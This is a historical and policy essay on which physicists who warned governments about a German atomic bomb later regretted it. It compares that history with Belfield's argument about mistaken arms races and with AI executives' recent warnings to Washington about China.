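Einstein gave a longer account in 1952, when Katsu Hara, editor of the Japanese magazine Kaizō, asked him why he had cooperated in producing the bomb when he knew how destructive it would be. Popular Science says Kaizō published his answer in 1953, but 1952 is more likely, because by February 1953 he was already replying to a Japanese reader who objected to it. This answer is the best documented of his statements. The Raab Collection, a dealer in historical documents, notes that the German draft is in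 Einstein's papers. The English manuscript belonged to Herbert Jehle, a physicist and former student of Einstein's who edited a newsletter on social responsibility in science.

Einstein told Kaizō that his part had been "a single act", signing a letter to Roosevelt. He said he had been well aware of the danger to mankind if the experiments succeeded, but the Germans might be working on the same problem with a good chance of success. He "did not see any other way out", although he had always been a convinced pacifist. He added that killing in war was no better than common murder, argued that preparing for war leads to war, and ended by praising Gandhi.

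Einstein's statement reads more like a defence than a sign that he never forgave himself, which is how Popular Science takes it. He explained why he had signed but did not say he should have done anything else. The Raab Collection also thinks he hoped to clear himself before the widest possible audience.

Einstein's defence was inaccurate on one point, because he had done more than sign one letter. In March and April 1940 he signed two more, pressing the government to move faster. His biographer Walter Isaacson, quoted in the Bulletin, writes that even in 1939 Einstein was "deeply involved" in writing and revising the letter and in deciding how to get it to the president. By 1952 Einstein had a strong reason to play down his role, since much of the public believed he had invented the bomb.

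### The letters to Shinohara

Seiei Shinohara, a Japanese philosopher and translator who had studied in Germany, wrote angrily to Einstein about his role in the atomic bomb. Einstein replied on the back of Shinohara's typed letter, without a greeting. They kept writing to each other until July 1954 and became friends, according to DW's *Einstein Ambiguous About the Bomb* (2005), which reported on the letters when Shinohara's widow made them public.

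Much of the argument was about the phrase "convinced pacifist". Shinohara took it to mean that Einstein rejected all force. In a letter that Bonhams' *A Closer Look* dates to 23 February 1953, Einstein answered that a convinced pacifist could accept force against an enemy whose unconditional aim was to destroy him and his people. Force against Nazi Germany, he wrote, had therefore been "justified and necessary".

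On 23 June 1953 Einstein wrote that he had "always condemned" the use of the bomb against Japan but could do nothing to prevent it. His claim that he couldn't prevent it is fair, since he had no place in the project and no say in how the government used the bomb. But he knew enough before Hiroshima to worry about the consequences. Wittner recounts that near the end of the war Einstein sent Bohr an impassioned appeal for scientists to lead the effort to prevent a nuclear arms race.

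In these letters, Einstein defended the warning but condemned the bombing. Jehle, who had refused to do war work in Germany, wrote an essay urging scientists to refuse it under every government, democratic or totalitarian. Bonhams says Einstein agreed with him wholeheartedly, cautioning only that the truth looks foolish to an insane person. A scientist who followed Jehle's rule in 1939 would not have helped the American government toward a bomb, whatever Germany was doing. Einstein seems to have agreed with the rule and defended his warning without working out how to reconcile the two.

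### The remark to Linus Pauling

In November 1954, five months before he died, Einstein talked with Linus Pauling, an American chemist who campaigned against nuclear weapons. According to Pauling's note of the conversation, Einstein said he had made "one great mistake" in his life by signing the letter to Roosevelt recommending that atom bombs be made, "but there was some justification – the danger that the Germans would make them".

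Later writers have been careless with this remark. Popular Science says Einstein wrote it in his diary, and others describe it as a letter to Pauling. The Jerusalem Post's *This Week in History* says he admitted it to "an old friend", though Pauling told the magazine Veery in 1993 that he had known Einstein "just moderately well" and used to visit him when on the East Coast. The diary involved was Pauling's, not Einstein's, which may explain Popular Science's mistake. Oregon State University's *Linus Pauling's Safe*, an inventory of Pauling's papers, lists a small Westinghouse pocket diary for 1954 among the dozens of notebooks he carried.

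So we know the remark only through Pauling, who had his own reasons to welcome it. He does seem to have been a fair witness, because he wrote down Einstein's excuse along with the confession. Most people who repeat the remark leave the excuse out. Popular Science and The Jerusalem Post both end the quotation before it. Live Science's *'Dreadful danger for all mankind'* keeps only the phrase "one great mistake", *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* has "the greatest mistake", and Wittner gives it as the worst mistake of Einstein's life. Belfield also omits the excuse when he uses the remark to caution people who work on AI.

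The remark is also wrong about the letter, in which Einstein did not recommend making atom bombs. Either he later remembered the letter as the newspapers had described it, or Pauling shortened what Einstein said.

Einstein sounded harsher about his warning in 1954 than in 1947. In 1947 he said he would have acted differently with knowledge he could not have had. In 1954 he used the word "mistake" and claimed only "some" justification. He may have meant only that the decision turned out badly, since people often call such a decision a mistake even if they would make it again on the same information. We can't be sure from a single sentence in another man's notes. The safest reading is that he regretted the warning because of what followed but still thought he'd had a real reason to give it.

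The saying that he should have become a watchmaker is not reliable evidence of Einstein's views. Today in Science History lists it as a misquotation, citing Ralph Keyes's *The Quote Verifier*, and traces the usual attribution to the New Statesman of April 1965, ten years after Einstein's death. He did write to an American magazine in the autumn of 1954 that if he were young again he would rather be a plumber or a peddler, but he was protesting against political pressure on American scholars, not discussing the bomb. Calaprice notes in *The Ultimate Quotable Einstein* that he had no premonition of the atomic age when he published his equation in 1905, though the watchmaker saying implies that he blamed his own physics for the bomb.

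### Szilárd

Szilárd left far more recollections than Einstein, and in them he did not apologise for the warning. He later praised Einstein for agreeing to sound an alarm that might well have proved false. He wrote that most scientists are afraid above all of making fools of themselves, and that Einstein was free of that fear. Szilárd thought a false alarm was a risk worth taking, which is about as direct an answer as he could have given to the charge that the physicists had raced an opponent who was not racing.

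Szilárd had learned from experience to act early on slight evidence. In his recorded *Reminiscences*, he describes keeping two packed suitcases in his room in Berlin and leaving for Vienna around the start of April 1933 on an empty train. The next day the same train was overcrowded, and the Nazis stopped it at the frontier and interrogated the passengers. He concluded that a person doesn't have to be much cleverer than other people, "just one day earlier". He also feared a German bomb before fission was discovered. Lanouette says that once Szilárd had thought of the chain reaction, he was afraid German scientists could be on the same track.

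His regret was over the use of the bomb on Japan. In a 1947 open letter to Stalin, he wrote that the bomb's existence and the way the United States had used it made a settlement between the two countries harder. Two years later he wrote a short story, *My Trial as a War Criminal*, in which the Soviet Union has won a third world war and prosecutes him for his part in the bomb. In a 1960 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he asked readers to suppose that Germany had dropped two atomic bombs on American cities and then lost the war. He had no doubt that the Americans would have called this a war crime and hanged the people responsible.

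Szilárd does not seem to have regretted staying on the project either. In the *Reminiscences* he complains that the Germans he knew before 1933 always asked what good it would do to oppose something, and that the moral point of view was "completely absent, or very weak". By that standard he had behaved well in 1945, when he organised a petition that had little chance of success. He had nearly moved from physics to biology in London in 1933, so his eventual move in 1946 need not have been penance.

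### Frisch and Peierls

Frisch and Peierls had gone further than Einstein by telling the British government to start producing a bomb at once. In his memoir, *What Little I Remember* (1979), Frisch wrote that people had often asked him why he and Peierls did not drop the idea and tell nobody. He answered that Britain was at war, that the idea was fairly obvious, and that some German scientists had very probably had it too and were working on it.

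Frisch wrote this more than thirty years after the war, when he knew that Germany had never come close to building a bomb, and he still thought it a sufficient answer. He overstated the case, since in 1940 he and Peierls had called a German bomb project only "quite conceivable", but his defence would work even with the weaker claim because he was arguing from the risk of keeping silent.

He was less comfortable about Hiroshima. He was at Los Alamos when the news came, and he remembered feeling almost sick as his friends rushed to book tables in Santa Fe to celebrate. He thought it ghoulish to celebrate so many sudden deaths, even of enemies. His unease was about the use of the bomb and about his colleagues, and he did not extend it to the memorandum.

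Peierls came closer to criticising his own conduct. In his memoir, *Bird of Passage* (1985), he regretted that the scientists had not insisted on more discussion with political and military leaders about what the bomb would do, though he was not sure it would have made any difference. His regret concerns the years between the memorandum and Hiroshima, when he and the others left the decisions to the government. He and Frisch had written in the 1940 memorandum that the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use, but they did little to press this point once the memorandum had succeeded. Peierls spent much of his later life working for arms control.

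### Franck, Rotblat and those who stayed

Franck wrote no memoir, and his clearest statement is still the Franck Report of June 1945, which argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. He had not warned any government about Germany, but he joined work that others had started and accepted the fear of a German bomb as the reason for it. "Regret" is an odd word for his position because he objected before the bombing.

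Rotblat had not petitioned a government either, but he had worked on the possibility of a bomb at Liverpool from the start of the war. In his 1985 essay he explained that he had wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one, and never imagined his own side dropping it. With hindsight he thought this reasoning was foolish, because a threat of retaliation would not have worked on Hitler, who might well have ordered the destruction of London from his bunker in Berlin even if it brought ruin on Germany.

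In his remark to Newsweek, Einstein regretted acting on a danger that turned out not to exist. Rotblat went further and doubted that the bomb would have protected anyone even if the danger had been real. His criticism applies equally to Frisch and Peierls, whose whole case for the bomb was that it would serve as a counter-threat. Yet he ended the essay by admitting that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

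He had left the project in 1944, so he had no reason to regret staying. Most of the scientists who did express that regret had not warned anyone about a German bomb. Richard Feynman, who was in his twenties at Los Alamos, told the BBC in 1981 that he had joined because of the German danger and that his real failure was not to reconsider when Germany was beaten. He said the thought had not occurred to him. Robert Wilson, who led an experimental division there, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he would have liked to think he would have walked away after the German defeat, and that he could not understand why he hadn't. Both men blamed themselves for what they did after May 1945 and did not criticize the warnings of 1939 and 1940.

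### Teller and Wigner

Teller drove Szilárd to Einstein's house in 1939 and later became the best-known advocate of the hydrogen bomb, but he came to regret the surprise attack on Japan. In *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962), he called it a mistake and wrote that the United States could first have exploded a bomb high over Tokyo as a demonstration. He had changed his mind since July 1945, when he refused to sign Szilárd's petition.

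Teller never regretted the work itself. In his *Memoirs* (2001) he said he was deeply sorry for the deaths and injuries, but he defended working on weapons by asking what would have happened if he and his colleagues had not. This defense is stronger when the rival is the Soviet Union, which did build a bomb, than when it is Germany. Teller had shifted his argument from Germany to the Soviet Union, so Germany's failure to build a bomb could not count against it.

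Wigner's regret was the opposite of Einstein's. In recollections told to the writer Andrew Szanton and published in 1992, he wished the American government had taken the physicists seriously in 1939. He thought it might then have had a bomb by late 1943, before Soviet armies moved into central Europe. The guess seems optimistic, given how much industry the bomb required. But Wigner had given the warning and learned that Germany had been far behind, and he still concluded that the government had been too slow. He also signed Szilárd's petition in July 1945, so it is hard to dismiss him as someone who simply wanted the bomb used.

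### Who urged a race and later regretted it?

Only Einstein fits the description of a scientist who urged a government to race a rival and later regretted it, and he fits it loosely. He never asked for a weapons programme, and he expressed only conditional regret in 1947 and offered an excuse with it in 1954. Frisch and Peierls urged a race much more plainly than he did, and neither took it back. Szilárd and Teller helped Einstein warn the US government and stood by the warning, but regretted the attack on Japan. Wigner also stood by the warning and wanted the work to go faster. Franck and Rotblat do not fit the description because they joined the work without having urged a government to begin it.

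| Person | Act | Later statement | Date | Kind of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | Signed the letter to Roosevelt and follow-up letters in 1940 | Would not have lifted a finger had he known the Germans would fail | 1947 | Conditional regret over the warning |
| Einstein | As above | Saw no other way out, given the German danger | 1952 | None; a defence of the warning |
| Einstein | As above | Had always condemned the use of the bomb on Japan | 1953 | Over the use |
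| Einstein | As above | "One great mistake", with "some justification" | 1954 | Over the warning, qualified; reported by Pauling |
| Szilárd | Started the American warning; worked on the project; wrote the petition | Americans would have called the same attack by Germany a war crime | 1960 | Over the use |
| Frisch | Co-wrote the memorandum; worked at Los Alamos | The idea was fairly obvious and Germans very probably had it too | 1979 | None over the warning; unease about the use |
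| Peierls | Co-wrote the memorandum; worked at Los Alamos | Scientists should have insisted on more discussion with leaders | 1985 | Over his conduct on the project |
| Franck | Worked at the Met Lab; chaired the Franck Report | Left no memoir; had opposed a surprise attack beforehand | 1945 | None; an objection to the use in advance |
| Rotblat | Worked on the bomb at Liverpool and Los Alamos; resigned | Deterrence would not have worked on Hitler, but he might do the same again | 1985 | Doubt about his reason for joining |
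| Teller | Helped with the 1939 letter; worked at Los Alamos | The surprise attack was a mistake; the weapons work was not | 1962, 2001 | Over the use |
| Wigner | Helped with the 1939 letter; worked at the Met Lab; signed the petition | The government should have moved faster | 1992 | None over the warning; regret at the delay |

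## Whether the warnings were justified when they were made

The scientists who later expressed regret knew by then that Germany had failed to build an atomic bomb. They did not know this in 1939 or 1940, and their warnings were justified on the evidence they had, even if the outcome was bad. Haydn Belfield largely accepts this, although he tells the physicists' story as a cautionary tale. The case for continuing to work on the bomb after late 1944 is much weaker.

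### Belfield's argument

In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Belfield examines what he calls a sprint, a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. He argues that the scientists' fear was mistaken because Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious nuclear programmes during the war. The American project was not needed to deter Hitler from using a bomb, so its main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. The Soviet Union then caught up in four years, largely by spying on the Americans.

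Belfield speculates that if the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, governments might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it. The timing is also a guess, but two points support it. No other major power rushed to build a bomb, and spending so much on one would have been harder to justify in peacetime. But a later bomb would not necessarily have been safer. One reader of the essay replied that the Soviet Union might have built it first and used it to expand its empire.

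Belfield's main lesson is that experts should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they urge their own government to sprint. Writing for people who work on AI, he suggested watching whether a rival's top researchers stop publishing, where its computing power is, and what its government spends. Frisch and Peierls had similarly proposed in 1940 looking into German uranium purchases and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius.

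Yet Belfield also writes that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning right based on what they knew at the time. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) makes much the same argument but goes further, calling them "surely right" to have pushed for the sprint in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. It also says that Szilárd, like Einstein, called his involvement the greatest mistake of his life, but this claim doesn't match Szilárd's own recollections.

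This concession is hard to reconcile with the lesson. Nobody in 1940 could have been highly confident that Germany was sprinting, and Frisch and Peierls admitted they had no information. Under Belfield's rule, they could have asked for better intelligence but not for production. If they were right to ask for production, the rule is too strict, at least for their case. Belfield could answer that a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, would be far more dangerous than a uranium project and so needs stronger evidence. That answer would be reasonable, but it depends on how dangerous the sprint would be as well as on the chance that a rival is racing.

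### Hindsight and the stakes

In a comment on Belfield's essay, a reader named Christian objected that it never considered what would have happened if the scientists' worst fears had been correct. He suspected hindsight bias, the tendency, once we know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. He argued that when an enemy's intentions are very uncertain, scepticism is not obviously the right response, and people should weigh the possible outcomes, which in this case included a murderous totalitarian regime getting nuclear weapons first.

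In recollections published by the American Institute of Physics, Szilárd describes shaking Fermi's hand after the first chain reaction in December 1942 and telling him it would go down as a black day in the history of mankind. He knew the work was dangerous, but he also thought that the Germans had the knowledge and the people to build a bomb, and that they would have forced the United States to surrender if it had no bomb of its own.

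Belfield replied to Christian that the scientists' actions between 1939 and 1942 were defensible. He found it more interesting that accurate information in 1944 did not stop the work. Another reader asked whether it was fair to call Einstein's letter a tragedy, as the essay's subtitle does, when the tragic part was continuing the work after Germany had given up. That seems right, and it shifts most of the criticism from those who gave the warnings to those who later ran the project.

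Hindsight can also make a warning seem better justified than it was. Einstein's letter looks well informed now that we know the German army had already started nuclear research, but he had very little evidence about Germany at the time. Whether a guess turned out to be right does not determine whether the warning was justified.

In a comment on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, a reader, Fredrik Lundberg, argued that there were at least two better ways to deal with a German bomb than building one. The Allies could win the war first, or sabotage the German work, as they did with some success at the heavy water plant in Norway. Both were real options by 1943. But in the spring of 1940, Britain could not count on winning the war and had not found a German plant to sabotage.

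### The missile gap

Belfield's other main case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American experts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union tested one successfully in August 1957, fifteen months before the United States did. In November 1957 the Gaither Report, written for the American government, warned of a gap. With enough missiles, the Soviet Union might destroy most American bombers on the ground and so escape retaliation.

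Daniel Ellsberg joined the effort to prevent this at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, in the summer of 1958. In his memoir, which Belfield quotes, he recalls working seventy-hour weeks and declining to join the generous pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect. He had read secret forecasts that the Soviets would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. In 1961 he learned of a new estimate that, he wrote, put the number at exactly four, when the United States had about forty.

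The intelligence estimates themselves, which the State Department has since published, give a less tidy picture:

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| National estimate of 1959, forecast for mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| Air Force figure in the same estimate | 185 |
| National estimate of June 1961 | 50–100 |
| National estimate of September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent in September 1961, for mid-1961 | About 50 |
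| Ellsberg's later account | 4 |

Belfield attributes the figure of four to the June 1961 estimate, but a later memorandum published by the State Department gives that estimate as 50 to 100 launchers and adds that this was probably too high. The estimate fell sharply in September, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The analysts allowed that the Soviet Union might be able to fire only a token salvo from a few launchers, perhaps including some at Plesetsk, the site Ellsberg names. Four may be a fair count of what they had actually found. The United States was ahead on every September figure except the Air Force's.

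Belfield also says that the Soviet Union decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958, but Soviet leaders had only postponed one. The September analysts thought the Soviet Union had decided to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first missiles while it developed a better one. They still believed that its leaders wanted several hundred launchers, and they expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963. Another estimate published by the State Department put the number operational by October 1963 at 105 to 120.

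The missile gap is still a better example for Belfield than the atomic bomb, because officials at the time had contrary evidence in an intelligence estimate, while Frisch and Peierls had no such assessment of Germany to consult. In that estimate, the State Department's 1959 *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, most of the intelligence chiefs agreed that the Soviet programme was "not a crash program". They calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 to cripple American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites, and they saw no sign of such an effort. The Air Force disagreed and forecast 880 by mid-1964. Even the lowest forecast for 1961, from the Army and Navy, was far too high, but a careful reader of the estimate would have had reason to doubt that the country was in a desperate race.

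Einstein called signing the letter a great mistake, but he said that the German danger gave it some justification. Ellsberg judged himself more harshly. He wrote that he and his colleagues had worked obsessively on the wrong problem and had "unintentionally, yet inexcusably" made the world less safe, and he did not think his false belief about the Soviet Union excused him.

### Errors in the other direction

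Belfield describes two more races that rested on mistaken beliefs about a rival. In the mid-1950s the United States built up its bomber fleet to more than 2,500 aircraft while its analysts believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers. The Soviet Union had about 30 of the relevant type in 1956. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed the Americans were cheating on the treaty banning such weapons. The United States had in fact closed its programme.

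A reader, Stefan, pointed out that the essay's two main cases both support its conclusion, while it mentions cases of the opposite error only briefly and does not let them affect its advice. Belfield agreed that two stories could not establish a pattern. He said he had wanted to give readers a memorable example that would prompt them to check, and had not tried to find out which error was more common.

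The clearest error in the opposite direction was the CIA's underestimate of how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In October 1946 its analysts expected one between 1950 and 1953, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this on 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later. In June 1945 Franck's committee, which had no intelligence service, had guessed three or four years, which was more accurate.

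The CIA's analysts had relied on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore. They continued to do so even though a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a month. Calcium that pure could be used to refine uranium, and 30 tons was enough to produce about 60 tons of the metal. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* shows that the analysts had also heard that the highest Soviet authority was seriously disturbed in 1947 by the lack of progress. This was probably true, but it gave them little basis for predicting when the work would succeed.

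American officials overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb and underestimated the Soviet Union's, partly because they judged both countries by the American program. In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about German progress and was judging Germany by American ambitions. After the war, the CIA's analysts applied the American timetable to the Soviet Union, although the Soviets had the help of spies and already knew that a bomb would work. As late as 2005, Steury repeated the wartime exaggeration about Germany in the CIA's own journal, writing that Heisenberg had been on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him.

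The missile estimates were also sometimes too low. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, analysts in the 1960s underestimated Soviet ICBM deployments by about as many launchers as they had overestimated them in the 1950s, although the error was a much smaller share of the force.

These cases do not show which error is more common, because nobody chose them systematically. They do make it unwise to assume that a feared rival is probably not racing. Belfield's advice to check whether the rival is racing still holds despite the objection, since better information would have helped in every case. But someone who remembers only his two main stories will expect to find that the rival is not racing.

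### An illustrative calculation

A warning could be right even though Germany would probably fail, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Nobody in 1940 made an estimate of this kind.

Suppose that a rival's sole possession of a weapon would cost a country 100 units of harm. The country's own programme would avert 80% of that loss, or 80 units, and would itself cost 5. If *p* is the chance that the rival succeeds, the programme averts 80*p* units of harm on average. Starting it pays when

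80*p* > 5, or *p* > 6.25%.

A programme may also provoke the rival into starting or speeding up its own. The Manhattan Project's leaders took this risk seriously. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that much of the project's secrecy was meant primarily to keep the Germans from finding out about it. If provocation adds an expected loss of 2, the total loss is 7 and the threshold rises to 8.75%.

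| Chance that the rival succeeds | Net benefit without provocation | Net benefit with provocation |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (1940) | 24 − 5 = +19 | 24 − 7 = +17 |
| 1% (late 1944) | 0.8 − 5 = −4.2 | 0.8 − 7 = −6.2 |

A physicist who in 1940 gave Germany a 30% chance of building an atomic bomb would have been right to recommend the Allied programme, even while expecting Germany to fail. Rabi made the same point in 1939, when Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if they might die of it. By late 1944, with Germany's chance at 1%, the German threat alone no longer justified the programme.

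The answer for 1940 depends heavily on the other inputs. At a 30% chance, the programme averts 24 units of harm, so it is not worthwhile if it causes more than 24. Someone who blames the Manhattan Project for the whole nuclear arms race might well put the figure that high. The share of the loss averted matters too. Rotblat later concluded that the threat of retaliation would not have deterred Hitler. If he was right and the programme would have averted only 15% of the loss, it would have averted 4.5 units of harm and caused 5.

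Belfield's demand for high confidence also makes sense if the programme's downside is large enough. A programme with a downside of 40 units, because it is dangerous even to the country running it, is justified only if the rival's chance of success is above 50%. But the same calculation is easy to abuse to justify a programme. If the loss from a rival's victory is 1,000 units instead of 100, and the programme's downside is still 5, the threshold falls to about 0.6%, and even the 1% chance of late 1944 justifies the programme. Anyone who calls a rival's victory a catastrophe can defend almost any project this way, unless they give equal thought to the harm their own project might do.

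The evidence needed to justify a warning also depended on what it asked the government to do. Einstein's requests in 1939 would have cost far less than an all-out effort to build a bomb, and would have helped the government learn whether such an effort made sense. They therefore required much less evidence about Germany than Frisch and Peierls's call for production did.

### Deciding again as evidence arrives

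The two rows of the table describe the same project, but the right answer differs because the evidence gradually changed. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final without an explanation for German scientists' early interest and the repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material. By June, Secretary of War Stimson was telling congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense. The documents found at Strasbourg in November only strengthened a conclusion that some officials had been approaching for a year.

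One of Belfield's readers suggested that the lesson should be to keep checking that the race is still on. Belfield answered that spending before 1942 was so low that there had hardly been a sprint. That is true, but the reader's rule is still better for this case. In 1940 there was little to check, and starting carried little risk. By 1944 the government had much better information, and the bombs were less than a year away.

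### What the calculation leaves out

Comparing a benefit of 0.8 with a cost of 5 in late 1944 is slightly unfair to the people who carried on. Stopping the project could not recover money already spent, so only the remaining cost should count. If that was 0.5, the threshold would have fallen to about 0.6%, and a 1% chance of a German bomb would have justified finishing. However, much of the cost of the bomb would come from what happened after it was built, and in 1944 all of that was still ahead. Money already spent can also distort people's judgement. In a comment on Belfield's essay, a reader named Pablo argued that people who have invested heavily in a project become much less likely to abandon it, even after good evidence that there is no race.

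The calculation also holds only if the target stays the same. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they were thinking of using the bomb against Japan instead of Germany. Japan had no serious bomb programme to deter. The case for using the bomb there depended on whether it would end the war sooner, how many people it would kill and how it would affect relations with the Soviet Union. The calculation includes none of these questions, and the warnings of 1939 and 1940 could not settle them.

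Finally, the person who gives the warning does not make the later decisions. Frisch and Peierls could choose whether to send their memorandum, but not whether the project would stop if Germany dropped out, so they should have counted the risk that it would continue. Suppose they had thought there was an even chance of the government carrying on, and that this would do a further 10 units of harm. That adds 5 to the expected harm, for a total of 12 with provocation, and raises the threshold to 15%. At 30% the warning is still justified, though by a smaller margin.

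Belfield said that scientists should not join in advocating a sprint just because it seems inevitable, and that they can leave, or threaten to leave, if the race turns out not to exist. Timing this was difficult for the physicists, because they had the most bargaining power in the early years, when they knew the least about Germany.

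## AI researchers and strategists who warn governments about China

Executives, investors and former officials have been warning the American government about Chinese AI since at least 2017. Most have asked it to help American companies build faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has mainly asked it to slow China down by keeping advanced chips from reaching it. People giving these warnings generally have better evidence about China than the physicists had about Germany in 1939 and 1940, but they also have much more to gain if the government believes them.

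### Altman's reported claim of 2017

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The same year Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep pace. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in an investigation for The New Yorker in April 2026. Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", a remark from the investigation that Transformer also quotes in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

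Some of the investigation's material came from Altman's competitors. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) mentions memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both left OpenAI to found their own companies. The remark about a sales pitch, however, came from a government official. If the report is accurate, Altman claimed far more than Einstein had, because he told officials that a crash programme already existed. Einstein had reported only a halt in uranium sales and some experiments in Berlin.

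### Schmidt, Aschenbrenner and Wang

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was not prepared enough. "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," it wrote. The commission asked for more federal research money, a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter export controls on the machines that make chips. Transformer describes the commission as stacked with industry insiders, and AI suppliers stood to gain from the extra spending, though the makers of chip machinery stood to lose Chinese customers. Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, was later one of the officials behind the broad chip controls of October 2022.

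Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and expected China's rulers to recognise how much AGI mattered. That expectation was a forecast, so evidence that China was not yet racing could not have refuted it. He called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity supply. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund. According to Transformer, it now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He therefore profits if the expansion happens, but an investor who sincerely believed the forecast would buy the same shares, so this doesn't show that he wrote the essay to raise money.

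*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government might run a national project to build superintelligence, says his essay brought the idea into the mainstream. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI", using as a model the program that Belfield treats as a cautionary tale.

Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. On 21 January 2025, the day after he attended President Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." The advertisement linked to a letter about China's growing AI capabilities, with a five-point plan for winning. Wang had previously told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and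 that the country that integrated new technology into warfare fastest would win. His company sold such technology to the military and had secured a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

### OpenAI's submission of March 2025

In March 2025 the White House was seeking comments for its forthcoming AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, replied that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". His main evidence was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January. He conceded that R1 reasoned at best as well as several American models, but he took it as a gauge of how close the competition was. He also called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and pointed out that Chinese law can require it to hand over user data. Such a law gives the state power over the company, but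 it doesn't show that officials direct its research.

Lehane made five sets of proposals. He asked Washington to shield AI companies from state laws. Legislators had already proposed 781 such laws that year. Companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable in existence. He wanted the right to train models on copyrighted material, because China probably had access to the same data. He also asked for more infrastructure, faster adoption of AI by government, and export controls that would shut out China while opening more of the world to American companies. He used a marketing term for that last aim, winning the "Serviceable Addressable Market".

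The arguments about state laws and copyright both say that a rule burdens American companies but not Chinese ones, so the government should remove it. This reasoning would justify removing almost any rule, including one that made AI safer, whether China is far behind or nearly level. Transformer counts more than 30 mentions of China in the document, with at least one in every policy proposal. By September 2026 Altman was speaking differently, and Fortune reported him saying that Trump and Xi Jinping would win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made a deal on AI development.

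### Amodei's case for holding China back

Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. This coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one. It would secure its supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. He wrote that the best outcome would be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the advantage they had at the end of the Cold War.

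Amodei called this strategy his current guess. He based it on what an authoritarian government could do with powerful AI, and did not estimate how advanced China's AI was. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests.

Three months later, R1 gave Amodei a Chinese model to discuss. Many commentators thought DeepSeek's success proved that export controls had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued the opposite, in three steps:

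1. The cost of training a model of a given ability was already falling about fourfold a year, so somebody was bound to produce a cheaper one. DeepSeek's had come close to American models seven to ten months older.
2. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. This was perhaps a half or a third of what a major American company had, so DeepSeek had not managed without chips.
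3. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

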